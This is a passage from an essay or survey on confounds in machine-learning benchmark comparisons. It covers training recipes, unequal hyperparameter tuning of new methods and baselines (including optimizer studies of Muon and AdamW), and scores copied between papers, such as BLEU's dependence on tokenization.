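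The reversal is uncertain because ResNet-50's true lead with A2 may be only about 0.1 points. Its 79.9 comes from a single run, and the average over 100 seeds was 79.72. On ImageNet-V2, DeiT-S is ahead with both recipes, although its 0.2-point lead with A2 is within the noise. There is much stronger evidence that the recipe affects the gap between the networks. Changing it shifts the gap by 1.5 points on ImageNet, far more than the seeds are likely to explain. With each network's own recipe, DeiT-S leads by 0.5 points.

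Wightman and colleagues applied their 600-epoch ResNet-50 recipe to other networks without adjusting it. ResNet-50 scored 4.3 points higher than with the PyTorch recipe, but EfficientNet-B0 scored 0.1 points lower than its published result, and the Transformer ViT-B scored 1.4 points lower. A table that used this recipe in every row would look controlled but would favor networks similar to ResNet-50.

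A shared training recipe is probably safer when the architectures are similar. Bender and colleagues tried tuning the learning rate and dropout separately for each of their mobile networks and gained nothing, so they used almost the same settings for all.

For less similar networks, researchers can hold the data fixed and tune the recipe for each one. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) trains each matched pair of language models on the same tokens in the same order, but searches over learning rates for every model. *ArchSpace* (2026), a framework for testing new language-model architectures, also requires the new model and its baseline to share training data, validation data and tokenizer. Tuning each model separately makes the amount of tuning a possible confound, which the next section covers.

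### ModernBERT and DeBERTaV3 on the same text

Researchers can rerun a training recipe described in a paper, but they cannot match undisclosed training data. ModernBERT's developers did not disclose its training data, so researchers could not tell how much of its reported win over DeBERTaV3 came from the data. *ModernBERT or DeBERTaV3?* avoided this problem by training a ModernBERT on the same text used to train a French DeBERTaV3.

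DeBERTaV3 and ModernBERT differ in both architecture and training objective. DeBERTaV3 represents a token's content and position separately when computing attention. It is trained with replaced-token detection, in which a small second network swaps some tokens for plausible alternatives and the main model predicts whether each token is the original. ModernBERT is trained with ordinary masked language modeling, and many of its architectural changes are meant to make it faster and let it accept longer texts.

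The shared French text contained 275 billion tokens, mostly from web pages, and the models used the same tokenizer. The comparison also included a model with the older RoBERTa design, trained on the same text. A second ModernBERT trained on a larger French collection that the researchers had filtered to remove low-quality documents. They searched for good fine-tuning settings for every model and averaged the results over five seeds.

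| Task | RoBERTa design | DeBERTaV3 design | ModernBERT | ModernBERT, filtered text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding names | 91.99 | 93.40 | 92.03 | 91.80 |
| Finding answers in a passage | 80.39 | 83.04 | 81.34 | 81.11 |
| Classifying reviews | 95.07 | 95.63 | 95.18 | 95.04 |
| Recognizing paraphrases | 92.00 | 93.06 | 92.79 | 92.55 |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 81.75 | 84.82 | 83.28 | 83.66 |

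On all five tasks, ModernBERT scores below the DeBERTaV3 design and above the RoBERTa design, though it beats the RoBERTa design by only 0.04 points on names. Each model was pretrained once, so the seeds cover only fine-tuning.

ModernBERT processed each token seven or eight times as fast as the DeBERTaV3 design. It needed about 1,300 GPU-hours for a trillion tokens, while the DeBERTaV3 design needed 2,700 for 275 billion. Much of this advantage comes from engineering. ModernBERT's software skips the padding that fills out short texts and uses a faster program for computing attention, and DeBERTa had neither feature at the time.

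*ModernELECTRA* describes software that now provides both for DeBERTa without changing the model's outputs. In a benchmark on one type of GPU, the software made training steps 1.6 times as fast for texts of 512 tokens and 9.8 times as fast for texts of 2,048. Software differences can therefore confound comparisons of speed, as data differences can confound comparisons of accuracy.

### What the French result can show

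The French result shows that ModernBERT's design is not always more accurate than DeBERTaV3's, but it cannot explain why ModernBERT scored higher in English. Among the smaller English models, ModernBERT's published GLUE average was 88.4 and DeBERTaV3's was 88.1. This gap is so small that a difference in language, test tasks or training recipe could reverse the order as easily as a difference in training data.

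ModernBERT's results on the filtered text are some evidence against data as the explanation. The filtered text contained more than three times as many tokens as the shared text, but ModernBERT's scores changed by less than 0.4 points on every task in the table, and four of the five went down. The model did learn faster early in training on the filtered text. However, the comparison covers only two collections of French text, and the tests may be too easy to reveal a difference.

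The best-recipe problem arises here too, because the researchers who ran the comparison had also built the French DeBERTaV3, while for ModernBERT they kept nearly all the settings of the English original. ModernBERT was also less stable in fine-tuning. Some of its question-answering runs failed to converge, which did not happen with the older designs. A recipe developed for French might have narrowed the gap.

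The choice of tasks affects the result even more. In a controlled English test with the same fine-tuning for every model, ModernBERT scored 41.6 on retrieval and DeBERTaV3 scored 20.2. *ModernELECTRA* also cites French embedding scores of 31.2 for the DeBERTaV3 design and 51.7 for the RoBERTa design. Both were trained on the same text, so differences in data cannot explain DeBERTaV3's weakness in French. *mmBERT* (2025) found a similar gap between multilingual models, 42.5 against 54.1, though those models were trained on different data.

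Researchers disagree about the cause. The team behind the French models attributes it to the architecture, which the team suspects is poor at combining token vectors into one document vector. *ModernELECTRA* attributes it to replaced-token detection, because that task only requires the model to classify tokens as original or replaced and gives it no incentive to retain their meaning.

In support of this, *ModernELECTRA* notes that DeBERTa models with masked training do not have the problem. Its own small English encoder uses DeBERTa's attention and replaced-token detection, plus an extra task of reconstructing nearby tokens. The encoder averages 51.1 on English embedding tests, compared with 50.9 for a masked encoder of similar size. Its developers did not train a version without the extra task, so they have not isolated its effect. But giving the task more weight raised embedding scores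 and lowered GLUE scores, which also suggests that the training objective is responsible for the problem.

This dispute also limits what the main French comparison can establish. Training on the same text removes data as a confound, but DeBERTaV3's advantage could come from its attention, its objective or both.

### Older designs retrained in 2026

A newer comparison of Latvian models partly supports the French result. Znotins (2026), in *Pretraining and Benchmarking Modern Encoders for Latvian*, trained all three designs on the same text, with the same tokenizer and 100 billion tokens each. The RoBERTa design dates from 2019. The table also includes XLM-RoBERTa, an existing multilingual model with essentially the same design.

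| Task | XLM-RoBERTa, existing | RoBERTa, retrained | DeBERTaV3 design | ModernBERT design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 47.6 | 50.7 | 54.2 | 48.0 |
| Grammatical acceptability | 44.4 | 59.0 | 64.2 | 57.1 |
| Finding names | 78.4 | 83.6 | 83.0 | 78.8 |
| Finding answers in a passage | 51.6 | 58.1 | 69.2 | 69.0 |
| Choosing a cause or effect | 51.0 | 61.8 | 76.2 | 63.7 |
| Sentence structure | 91.3 | 92.7 | 92.9 | 92.4 |
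| Word senses | 65.4 | 71.4 | 78.9 | 73.8 |

The DeBERTaV3 design is again the best overall, although its lead over ModernBERT on finding answers is negligible. The confirmation is only partly independent, because Znotins used the French team's recipe for DeBERTaV3. Znotins did not test retrieval, where DeBERTaV3 is weakest.

The French and Latvian results differ on whether ModernBERT improves on RoBERTa. In Latvian, the retrained RoBERTa is ahead of ModernBERT on four tasks and behind on three, with its largest deficit, 10.9 points, on finding answers. The two Latvian models used the same data and tokenizer, but their training recipes were only similar. RoBERTa trained on stretches of 512 tokens, while ModernBERT started with 1,024 and later moved to about 8,000, so the longer texts may explain some of the 10.9-point gap. Znotins also halved ModernBERT's learning rate to keep training stable.

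If XLM-RoBERTa had been the only RoBERTa baseline, ModernBERT would have looked better than RoBERTa on every task. ModernBERT beats XLM-RoBERTa by 12.7 points on grammatical acceptability but trails the retrained version by 1.9 points. The retraining changed the vocabulary and the range of languages as well as the text, so the improvement is not due to better Latvian data alone. *Beyond IceBERT* (2026) points out a similar problem in an influential Icelandic study, whose models differed in vocabulary, training data, size and length of training.

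Pretraining data can also matter more than architecture in image models. *Do Foundation Models Know Geometry?* (2026) tested how well the vectors from frozen encoders predict finger measurements from photographs of hands. With the same ImageNet pretraining, an image Transformer explained 37.9% of the variation and a convolutional network 40.5%. Pretraining the convolutional network on a larger version of ImageNet raised its result by 5.0 percentage points, almost twice the gap between the architectures. The Transformer had about 50% more parameters, so that gap is not due to architecture alone.

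Retraining an older model can leave some differences in place. *Supervision, Not Architecture* (2026) compares Transformers with R2D2, an older convolutional model for finding matching points in images. R2D2 was retrained on the Transformers' data and scored 0.304 on the strictest measure, slightly below the published model's 0.321. The Transformers' loss also had a term that R2D2's lacked, and removing it from one Transformer lowered a score from 20.90 to 18.70. Both differences probably favored the Transformers, which strengthens the finding that they did worse than R2D2.

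### When the recipe is part of the method

Developers often design an architecture and its recipe together, and Wightman and colleagues argue that the two "should be optimized jointly". On this view, training a new network with an old recipe would be unfair, because nobody would use the network that way. Giving the new recipe to the old network may also seem wrong, since the recipe is part of the developers' invention.

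Whether the recipe counts as part of the method depends on what the paper claims. If it claims that its architecture and recipe work better as a package, comparing them with the best available older package is reasonable. If it attributes the improvement to the architecture, the older network should get every new ingredient that it can use. Label smoothing and RandAugment work with an unmodified ResNet, so their benefits are not evidence for a new architecture, even if its developers adopted them at the same time. It is more reasonable to count an ingredient as part of the method if it works only with the new architecture, but researchers have to try it on the old one to know whether that is true.

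*Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026) uses a language model to design networks and their training recipes together, then separates the effects of architecture and recipe in two ways. In one test, the language model kept its first architecture and spent 160 trials adjusting only the recipe. This improved results on all six tasks, but searching for new architectures improved them far more on five.

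In the other test, the researchers retrained the final architectures with the fixed training recipe of einspace, an earlier approach to architecture search. The new architectures still beat einspace's on four of the six tasks, so their advantage there does not depend on the new recipe. On one of the other two tasks, a fluid-flow problem, the new recipe used 1,000 training passes and einspace's used 200. The longer training probably explains part of the original gap on that task.

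## Unequal tuning of the new method and the baseline

When each method has its own recipe, researchers must decide how many settings to try for each. They usually try many settings while developing a new method, then run the baseline with its published or default settings. This favors the new method even if the two are equally good, because papers report the best score found, and the best of many tries tends to beat the best of a few.

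### The best of k tries

Suppose a researcher tries k settings at random, and their scores are independent draws from the same distribution. Let F(x) be the probability that a single score is at most x. The best score is at most x only if all k scores are, which has probability F(x)^k. This probability shrinks as k grows, so the best score tends to rise.

The result is simple when scores are spread evenly between 70 and 80. On average, k random points divide that range into k + 1 equal gaps, and the best point lies one gap below the top:

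E[best of k] = 70 + 10 × k/(k + 1)

| Settings tried | 1 | 4 | 9 | 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected best score | 75.0 | 78.0 | 79.0 | 79.5 |

If the baseline gets one try and the new method gets 19, the new method leads by 4.5 points on average, even though both sets of scores come from the same distribution. Giving the baseline three more tries would cut the lead by 3 points. The lead also grows with the spread of the scores. For a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the expected best score is about 1.2σ above the mean with 5 tries and about 2.2σ with 50.

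Some of this gain can be real. If some settings are better than others, the tuned system will still be better when someone retrains it, and the only mistake is crediting the method with a gain that the baseline could also have had. If the scores differ only because of the random seed, the gain is luck and disappears on retraining.

Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, measured the effect for two optimizers, which determine how each training step changes a network's weights. AdamW, the usual choice for language models, adjusts the step size for each weight separately. Muon, a newer optimizer, treats each matrix of weights as a whole. The researchers tried 23 configurations of each optimizer on four small tasks, two with text and two with images. They then calculated how far the best of a few randomly chosen configurations would fall short of the best of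 all 23, measured by validation loss averaged over training.

| Configurations tried | AdamW's shortfall | Muon's shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.52% | 13.66% |
| 5 | 0.42% | 1.69% |
| 10 | 0.09% | 0.67% |

A paper that tried ten configurations of Muon and one of AdamW would therefore put AdamW at a disadvantage of about 7%. With equal tuning and training data, Muon's advantage on the two language models was only 3.3% and 4.5%. The comparison is rough because the 7% figure combines text and image tasks, but it suggests unequal tuning can matter more than the choice of optimizer.

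### Ten optimizers against a tuned AdamW

Many papers have claimed that a new optimizer trains language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tuned AdamW and ten alternatives with equal care before comparing them in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*.

| What the optimizer is designed to do | Optimizers |
|---|---|
| Reduce the noise in AdamW's steps | NAdamW, Mars, Cautious |
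| Use less memory | Lion, Adam-mini |
| Treat each weight matrix as a whole | Muon, Scion, Kron, Soap |
| Estimate how the loss curves | Sophia |

They trained models with 130 million, 300 million, 520 million and 1.2 billion parameters, each on one, two, four and eight times the "Chinchilla" amount of text. That amount is about 20 tokens per parameter, which earlier research had found to be the best use of a fixed computing budget. To measure speedup, they fitted a curve of AdamW's loss against the number of training tokens. If another optimizer reached some loss with 10 billion tokens and AdamW would need 13 billion according to the curve, the speedup was 1.3.

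A full search at every size would have cost too much, so they worked in three phases:

1. In six of the smaller cases, they changed one setting at a time, kept any change that lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeated this until nothing helped. For AdamW, they searched over eight settings, including learning rate, weight decay and batch size.
2. In six more cases with 300 or 520 million parameters, they searched only the settings whose best values had shifted with model size or amount of text.
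3. They fitted formulas to the best values and used them to predict good settings for the largest model. To check the predictions, they ran a full search for AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters, and the predicted settings came within 0.003 of the best loss.

Many optimizer papers had copied AdamW's settings, including a peak learning rate of 0.0006, from the recipe for GPT-3, a 2020 language model. Wen and colleagues found that changing only the learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with about 100 million parameters. In their search at 130 million parameters, the best rate was 0.008, more than ten times the copied rate. As with ResNet-50, an outdated recipe had weakened the baseline.

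No optimizer was more than about 1.4 times as fast as the tuned AdamW. The optimizers that treat matrices as a whole were about 1.3 times as fast on models with up to 520 million parameters, but Muon and Soap were only about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. At that size, lower loss no longer led to better benchmark results. With eight times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of text, the model trained with AdamW averaged 67.15% on ten benchmarks, and the one trained with Muon averaged 66.98%.

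Soap's developers tuned AdamW separately in their own paper and claimed a speedup of 1.4, which was among the claims that Wen and colleagues note were closest to their own measurements. This fits Wen and colleagues' view that weak baselines produced the larger claims. Poor tuning does not fully explain those claims, however. Sophia's developers also tuned AdamW's learning rate, but their software did not fully shuffle the training text, which made the best rate for AdamW much lower than it would otherwise have been.

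### Rankings that change before training ends

Training usually ends with a gradual reduction in the learning rate, called decay. Wen and colleagues found that the loss curves of two optimizers can cross several times during decay, so the optimizer with the lower loss halfway through may end with the higher loss. Some settings also lower the loss quickly at first and then stop helping. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend comparing only finished runs.

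The same optimizer can appear faster in one run than in another because the runs have different planned lengths. Dahl, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms*, trained ResNet-50 with AdamW for either 186,666 or 233,333 steps. Their tuning search gave the same settings for both lengths, and the final error rates were almost identical, at 22.7% and 22.6%. But the longer run made slower progress before the end because its learning rate fell more gradually.

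Unequal tuning is a problem when a new paper reports reaching an old paper's score in fewer steps. The earlier researchers may have chosen a generous number of steps because they wanted the lowest possible error. Their method might have reached nearly the same score in far fewer steps if they had tuned it for speed.

### Why identical settings are unfair too

A comparison can be unfair even when both methods use the same settings, because optimizers, like architectures, can need different ones. For example, weight decay worked best at about 0.6 for Lion and about 0.1 for AdamW, so a paper that used either value for both would underrate one of them. Kron also needed a weight decay of about 0.5, which Wen and colleagues write was crucial for it to beat AdamW.

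A single setting shared by both methods can determine which one scores higher. Nado, Shallue and colleagues (2021), in *A Large Batch Optimizer Reality Check*, trained ResNet-50 with 32,768 images per step to compare LARS, an optimizer designed for such large batches, with Nesterov momentum, a much older one. They tried two shapes for the learning rate's initial rise from zero. The table gives median accuracies over 50 runs.

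| Shape of the rise | Nesterov | LARS |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 75.79 | 75.97 |
| Slow start, then faster | 75.92 | 75.69 |

LARS does better than Nesterov when both use the straight line, but worse when both use the slow start. When each uses the shape that works better for it, they are only 0.05 points apart.

Shared settings can also favor the older method. *Muon in Vision Transformers* (2026) replaced AdamW with Muon in an existing image-training program and kept the other settings, including learning rates tuned for AdamW, so it describes its results as a lower bound on what Muon could achieve.

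*LSTM: A Search Space Odyssey* (2015), an early comparison of nine versions of the LSTM network, avoided unequal tuning by searching for good settings separately for each version on each dataset.

### The dispute over Muon

*Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi, 2025) describes a similar study from about the same time. Semenov and colleagues also tuned every optimizer, and trained about 2,900 models. They found that Mars and another optimizer, AdEMAMix, did better than Muon, while Wen and colleagues found Muon clearly ahead of Mars. Wen and colleagues did not test AdEMAMix, so the direct conflict is over Mars.

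Wen and colleagues suspect that the main cause is batch size. In their most thoroughly tuned experiments, Semenov and colleagues used batches of about 16,000 or 131,000 tokens, while Wen and colleagues used at least 400,000. Small batches give noisier estimates of how to change the weights. Mars and AdEMAMix average out some of this noise, so their advantage should be larger when batches are small.

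Some independent evidence suggests that batch size affects the ranking of optimizers. Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026), in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, found that Muon and Soap still worked well with batches of up to 100 million tokens, while AdamW got worse. But they did not test Mars, and Semenov and colleagues' results for Mars do not fit the explanation well. Mars did poorly with their smallest batches and rose to second place at 262,000 tokens. It was also well ahead of Muon on a 720-million-parameter model with batches of a million tokens, a size that should have suited Muon.

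For that larger model, Wen and colleagues point to differences in tuning. They found that the best learning rates for models of similar size were between 0.004 and 0.008, while Semenov and colleagues used 0.001 to 0.002, partly carried over from smaller models. One of Semenov and colleagues' own tests supports this criticism. When they tried five learning rates on a small model, both Soap and D-Muon, a version of Muon, did best at the highest, 0.002, so an even higher rate might have been better.

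The version of Muon also matters. Basic Muon applies no weight decay to the weight matrices, whereas D-Muon applies it to all weights. Semenov and colleagues found D-Muon much better at every size they compared, and they attribute most of the difference to weight decay. A table that lists only "Muon" doesn't show which version was tested. Different learning rates seem more likely than different batch sizes to explain the conflicting results for Mars, but nobody has rerun both studies with only one of these differences removed.

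Researchers also disagree about whether Muon's advantage shrinks as models grow. In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tuned each optimizer on a model with 190 million parameters, then adjusted the learning rate and weight decay by formula for larger models. Muon, Soap and a related optimizer, Shampoo, stayed about 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW up to 1.4 billion parameters. When they scaled Muon's settings by a rule that works well for AdamW, its advantage at the largest size fell below 1.1. They measured efficiency in computation instead of tokens and used only the Chinchilla amount of text, so their 1.4 does not directly contradict the 1.1 cited earlier.

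The 1.1 figure also seems to depend on the training recipe. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, again found a gain of about 10% for Muon with ordinary weight decay at 1.2 billion parameters. The gain rose to 20–30% when the researchers replaced weight decay with a rule that holds the size of each weight matrix constant.

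### Older methods that caught up after retuning

Unequal tuning had already misled researchers about language models before these disputes. In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) retuned the LSTM, then about twenty years old, and two newer designs with better reported results: the recurrent highway network (RHN) and NAS, which was designed by an automatic search. An automatic tuner chose the settings for all three, using about 1,500 trials in a typical search.

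They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, so lower is better. These are the scores on two collections of text for models with about 24 million parameters:

| Model | Penn Treebank, earlier published score | Penn Treebank, retuned | Wikitext-2, retuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 | 65.9 |
| RHN | 65.4 | 62.2 | 75.6 |
| NAS | 64.0 | 59.7 | 69.8 |

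The LSTM went from last to first on Penn Treebank. It improved by 10.7 points, compared with 3.2 for RHN and 4.3 for NAS. Melis and colleagues think the newer models gained less because their developers had already tuned them more thoroughly, though they acknowledge that their setup may have favored LSTMs.

"On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models" found that luck explains little of the improvement from tuning. When the best models were retrained with new seeds, their average perplexity was only about one standard deviation worse than the tuner's best, and the paper estimates that a gap of 1.0 is reliable. Reusing settings tuned for another dataset made a much larger difference. On Wikitext-2, a one-layer LSTM had a perplexity (lower is better) of 76.3 with settings tuned for Penn Treebank, which earlier papers normally used, and 65.9 with settings tuned for Wikitext-2.

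The best-of-k problem also affects this study and favors the LSTM. The researchers tried LSTMs with one, two and four layers but only one depth for each of the other designs. A one-layer LSTM scored 59.5 on Penn Treebank, almost the same as the one-layer NAS model's 59.7. The evidence that the LSTM beats NAS is therefore weak on Penn Treebank but stronger on Wikitext-2, where the one-layer LSTM leads by 3.9 points.

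Four years later, Nado and colleagues found a similar problem with LAMB, an optimizer for training BERT with very large batches. LAMB's developers had claimed that Adam, the older optimizer it is based on, could not match it when batches exceeded 16,384 text sequences. Nado and colleagues retuned Adam and compared it with LAMB's published scores on the SQuAD question-answering test.

| Sequences per step | Training steps | LAMB, published | Adam, retuned |
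|---|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | 15,625 | 91.48 | 91.58 |
| 65,536, then 32,768 | 8,599 | 90.58 | 91.04 |

Adam matched or beat LAMB in both cases, but tuning was probably not the only reason. The old baseline used BERT's public code, which left out a standard correction to Adam's early steps and had an error that made the learning rate jump. More than 3,000 copies of that code on GitHub had the same error. The results refute the claim that Adam fails at these batch sizes, but they do not show that Adam is the better optimizer, because Nado and colleagues did not retune LAMB.

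### What an equal tuning budget can mean

Equal tuning could mean giving both methods the same number of trials, the same amount of compute, or the same range of settings to search. These criteria can conflict, and each can favor one method.

Giving each method the same number of tuning trials favors the slower method, because its trials get more total computing time. Akhtar and colleagues tried 23 configurations of each optimizer, but in their final runs Muon processed data at 34–47% of AdamW's speed. At those speeds, 23 Muon trials take as long as roughly 50 to 70 AdamW trials. Equal trials also favor a method with fewer settings to tune. Sixteen trials can test every combination of four values per setting if a method has two settings, but only two values per setting if it has four.

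New methods often add settings to tune. *Mogrifier LSTM* (2019) used the same automatic tuner for an ordinary LSTM and a modified one, but the modified network had two extra settings. If both networks got the same number of trials, the tuner would have to search a larger space for the modified one. Giving the modified network more trials would also give it more chances at a lucky score.

Equal computing time favors methods that need less computation or have more efficient software. In Akhtar and colleagues' tests, Muon's update step took 56–70% of the training time, but Wen and colleagues cite earlier work that cut the overhead of such optimizers to less than 10%. The number of Muon trials that fit in the same computing budget could therefore vary widely between implementations. The choice of budget also affects the final comparison. With equal training time instead of equal data, AdamW beat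 Muon on both of Akhtar and colleagues' language models, though Muon still won on images. *Navigating LLM Valley* (Ranganath, 2026) also considers memory, since an optimizer that saves memory may allow a larger model but need more text to reach the same loss.

Searching the same range for both methods works well when they are similar, as with the coreference systems that shared an encoder, but it can fail when they differ. For example, a weight-decay range that stops at 0.3 includes AdamW's best value but not Lion's. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives Muon a wider range of learning rates than AdamW because the two optimizers' steps differ in scale. But choosing separate ranges requires judgement, and a method whose range is chosen well gains a large advantage from that alone.

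Dahl and colleagues measured that advantage by comparing two search ranges for tuning AdamW. They drew 100 configurations from a narrow range and another 100 from a broad range that contained it, then simulated searches with 20 trials. The typical error with ResNet-50 on ImageNet was 23.3% for the narrow range and 24.3% for the broad one; with an image Transformer, it was 22.0% and 23.6%. The narrow range did better on all eight tasks, although the optimizer and number of trials were the same.

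To choose a good narrow range, researchers need to know roughly where the best settings are, which they learn from earlier tuning. That tuning includes years of other people's work on an old method and all the trials a new method's developers ran before the official search began. Dahl and colleagues consider this hidden effort nearly impossible to measure, so they treat the search procedure as part of the method. They would compare, say, AdamW with a stated range and 20 trials against Muon with its own range and 20 trials. Their benchmark, AlgoPerf, requires entrants to use the same search procedure on every task, which makes it harder to benefit from hidden tuning on any one of them.

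That approach suits engineers who can run only a few trials, but it may underrate a method that would do better after a longer search. Wen and colleagues instead kept searching until no change to a single setting helped, so every optimizer had the same stopping rule but not necessarily the same number of trials. Changing two settings together might still have lowered the loss, and some optimizers could have gained more from this than others.

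## Scores copied from other papers

A score depends on how a team measured it as well as on the system's encoder, data and tuning. Two teams can get different scores for the same finished system if they use different text preprocessing, prompts, software, or versions of the metric or test set. A researcher who copies a score into a new table usually copies only the number, without these details, so any difference in measurement becomes another confound.

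### How BLEU depends on tokenization

Machine translation has the best-documented history of this problem. Its dominant metric, BLEU, measures how closely a system's output matches a human translation, called the reference. A program splits both texts into tokens and finds the share p_n of the output's n-token sequences that also occur in the reference, for n from 1 to 4. The score is

BLEU = 100 × BP × (p_1 × p_2 × p_3 × p_4)^(1/4)

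BP is a penalty that falls below 1 when the output is shorter than the reference. Without it, a system could score well by translating only the words it was sure of.

The shares depend on what counts as a token. Suppose the output is "A rich-text editor works" and the reference is "The rich-text editor works". If "rich-text" is one token, three of the output's four tokens match, or 75%. If the program splits it into "rich" and "text", four of five match, or 80%, although the translation is the same.

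Post (2018), in *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, measured this effect on the output of one system from a 2017 translation competition. These are three of the twelve language directions:

| Direction | Common tokenizer | Same, with compounds split | Competition's own tokenizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| German to English | 31.2 | 31.7 | 33.0 |
| English to Turkish | 18.5 | 18.7 | 19.9 |
| English to Russian | 33.3 | 33.3 | 32.0 |

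The gap between the highest and lowest score averaged about 1 point over the twelve directions and reached 1.8 for German to English. Readers cannot correct for this by adding a fixed amount, because the competition's tokenizer raises the German score and lowers the Russian one. Ignoring capital letters widens the gap further, so one paper could report 31.2 and another 34.2 for the same German-to-English translations.

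The number of reference translations and the version of the test set also affect BLEU scores. The same system scored 22.04 from English to Finnish with one reference translation and 25.25 with two. A popular English-to-German test set from 2014 has two versions, with 2,737 and 3,004 sentences, and many researchers did not know this. Post also tried to determine how seven well-cited papers had computed BLEU and could not for four of them, including the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer.

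To fix this, Post released a program called SacreBLEU. It downloads the test set and references itself, so researchers cannot alter them, and applies its own tokenization. It also prints a short string that records the settings, such as the test set, the treatment of capitals, the number of references and the program's version. Researchers can compare two SacreBLEU scores if the strings match.

### One translation with six scores

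Marie, Fujita and Rubino (2021), in *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research*, examined 769 papers published at the main computational linguistics conferences from 2010 to 2020. Few papers from before 2015 compared their systems with scores copied from other papers, but nearly 40% of those from 2019 and 2020 did. The true share may be higher, because Marie and colleagues assumed that a paper had not copied scores unless they found evidence that it had.

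They then took the output of two strong systems from a 2020 competition and scored it several times with SacreBLEU, each time after processing the output and the reference in a way that translation researchers commonly use.

| Processing before scoring | Japanese to English | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.5 | 36.6 |
| All letters in lower case | 26.9 | 38.2 |
| Punctuation standardized | 25.5 | 37.8 |
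| Tokenized | 26.7 | 37.1 |
| Tokenized, punctuation standardized | 26.8 | 38.5 |
| The same, with more aggressive splitting | 27.8 | 39.5 |

The Chinese-to-English score changes by 2.9 points even though the translation is the same. In the competition, only 1 point separated the first and fifth systems on that task. A team could have taken the fifth-place system's output, processed it as in the last row, and appeared to beat the winner's published score easily.

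SacreBLEU prevents this mistake if everyone gives it unprocessed text and reports the version string. In 2020 many researchers still did not use it. Some compared a SacreBLEU score with one from a different program, and others left out the version string.

Even perfect use of SacreBLEU would leave two problems. First, a copied score comes without the translations behind it, so researchers cannot run a significance test, which would compare the two systems' outputs on many random samples of the test sentences to see whether the lead holds up. Second, SacreBLEU standardizes scoring but not training. Marie and colleagues trained English-to-German systems after discarding sentence pairs above a length limit, a step so routine that papers rarely describe it. The system scored 30.9 with a limit of 120 tokens and 26.6 with a limit of 60.

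Many papers had several of these faults at once. Of the 218 papers from 2019 and 2020, 38 relied on BLEU alone, copied scores from other papers for comparison, used neither SacreBLEU nor a significance test, and compared systems that used different data.

### What language-model reports compare

The technical reports that developers often publish with new language models also copy scores. In *The novelty exposed*, Türkoğlu (2026) studied 40 of these reports, dating from 2020 to 2026. Türkoğlu drew them at random, within groups of years, from the 64 suitable reports linked in the documentation for the Transformers library of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models.

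Two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, independently coded every report and supplied a quotation for each judgement. A script checked that the quotations appeared in the reports, and a third model, Grok 4.7, settled disagreements. Türkoğlu measured the agreement between the first two models with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Kappa was 0.73 on whether a report copied scores, 0.77 on whether the developers reran the models they compared, and 0.67 on how well they tested a claim.

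In 22 of the 40 reports, some or all of the comparison scores came from other reports. In 18 of these 22, the copied scores appear beside scores the developers measured themselves, so neighboring rows may come from different procedures. In another 8 reports, the developers reran the compared models under one setup. The coders recorded neither practice in the remaining 10.

Türkoğlu also looked at claims that some part of the architecture or training was new. Twelve reports made no such claim, and the other 28 made 73 in total.

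| Evidence for the claimed novelty | Claims |
|---|---|
| Comparison with and without it, at equal model size, data and tokens | 19 |
| Comparison that also changed other things | 20 |
| No comparison | 34 |

These counts are less certain than the ones for copying. The kappa of 0.67 covers only the 51 claims that both coders found. Another 53 appeared on just one coder's list, and the third model decided which of them to keep. No human has checked the coding. The sample also leaves out 80 architectures whose documentation links to no paper, and Türkoğlu notes that these are the least documented.

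A paper can avoid copying scores and still fail to test a claim. "Mistral 7B" reports scores from rerunning every compared model with the developers' own evaluation software, which makes the comparison of systems much fairer. But it reports no test with and without the two attention techniques it presents as the model's main features, so readers cannot tell how much either contributed.

Türkoğlu proposes seven rules for release reports. The coding measured how many reports already follow the first five.

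| Rule | Reports that follow it |
|---|---|
| Test each new part with and without it, or state that nobody did | 4 of 28 |
| Report more than one training run, or state that there was only one | 4 of 40 |
| Rerun compared models under one setup, and mark any copied scores | 8 of 40 |
| Make the model available for outside evaluation, and report any results | 8 of 40 |
| Disclose the data mixture, number of tokens and computing power | 1 of 40 |
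| Separate new parts from adopted ones, and give the origin and usual name of each adopted part | Not measured |
| Describe how the code differs from the most similar public model | Not measured |

The counts are somewhat stricter than the rules, because a report that admitted a claim was untested would satisfy the first rule but would not count in the coding. Most of the rules take little effort to follow, since a developer who cannot afford a second training run can still report that there was only one. Türkoğlu has no evidence that the rules would improve reports, and acknowledges that developers may not want to draw attention to untested claims.

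### Prompts, sampling and evaluation code

A copied language-model score leaves out even more information than a copied BLEU score, because the model's answers also depend on how a team runs it. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested nine small reasoning models on mathematics problems, varying one condition at a time. One of their tests, AIME'24, has only 30 problems, so a single answer changes the score by 3.3 points.

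| What changed | How far scores moved |
|---|---|
| Random seed | Up to 15 points |
| Temperature (how randomly the model picks each token) | Up to 15 points |
| Top-p (how many unlikely tokens it may pick from) | Up to 8 points |
| Computer cluster | Up to 8 points |
| Evaluation program | 0 points for one model, 4.5 for another |

Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend averaging over at least ten runs on small tests. Averaging over many runs reduces the effect of the seed but does not remove the effect of temperature. The published scores they collected came from 1 to 64 runs, at temperatures between 0 and 0.7.

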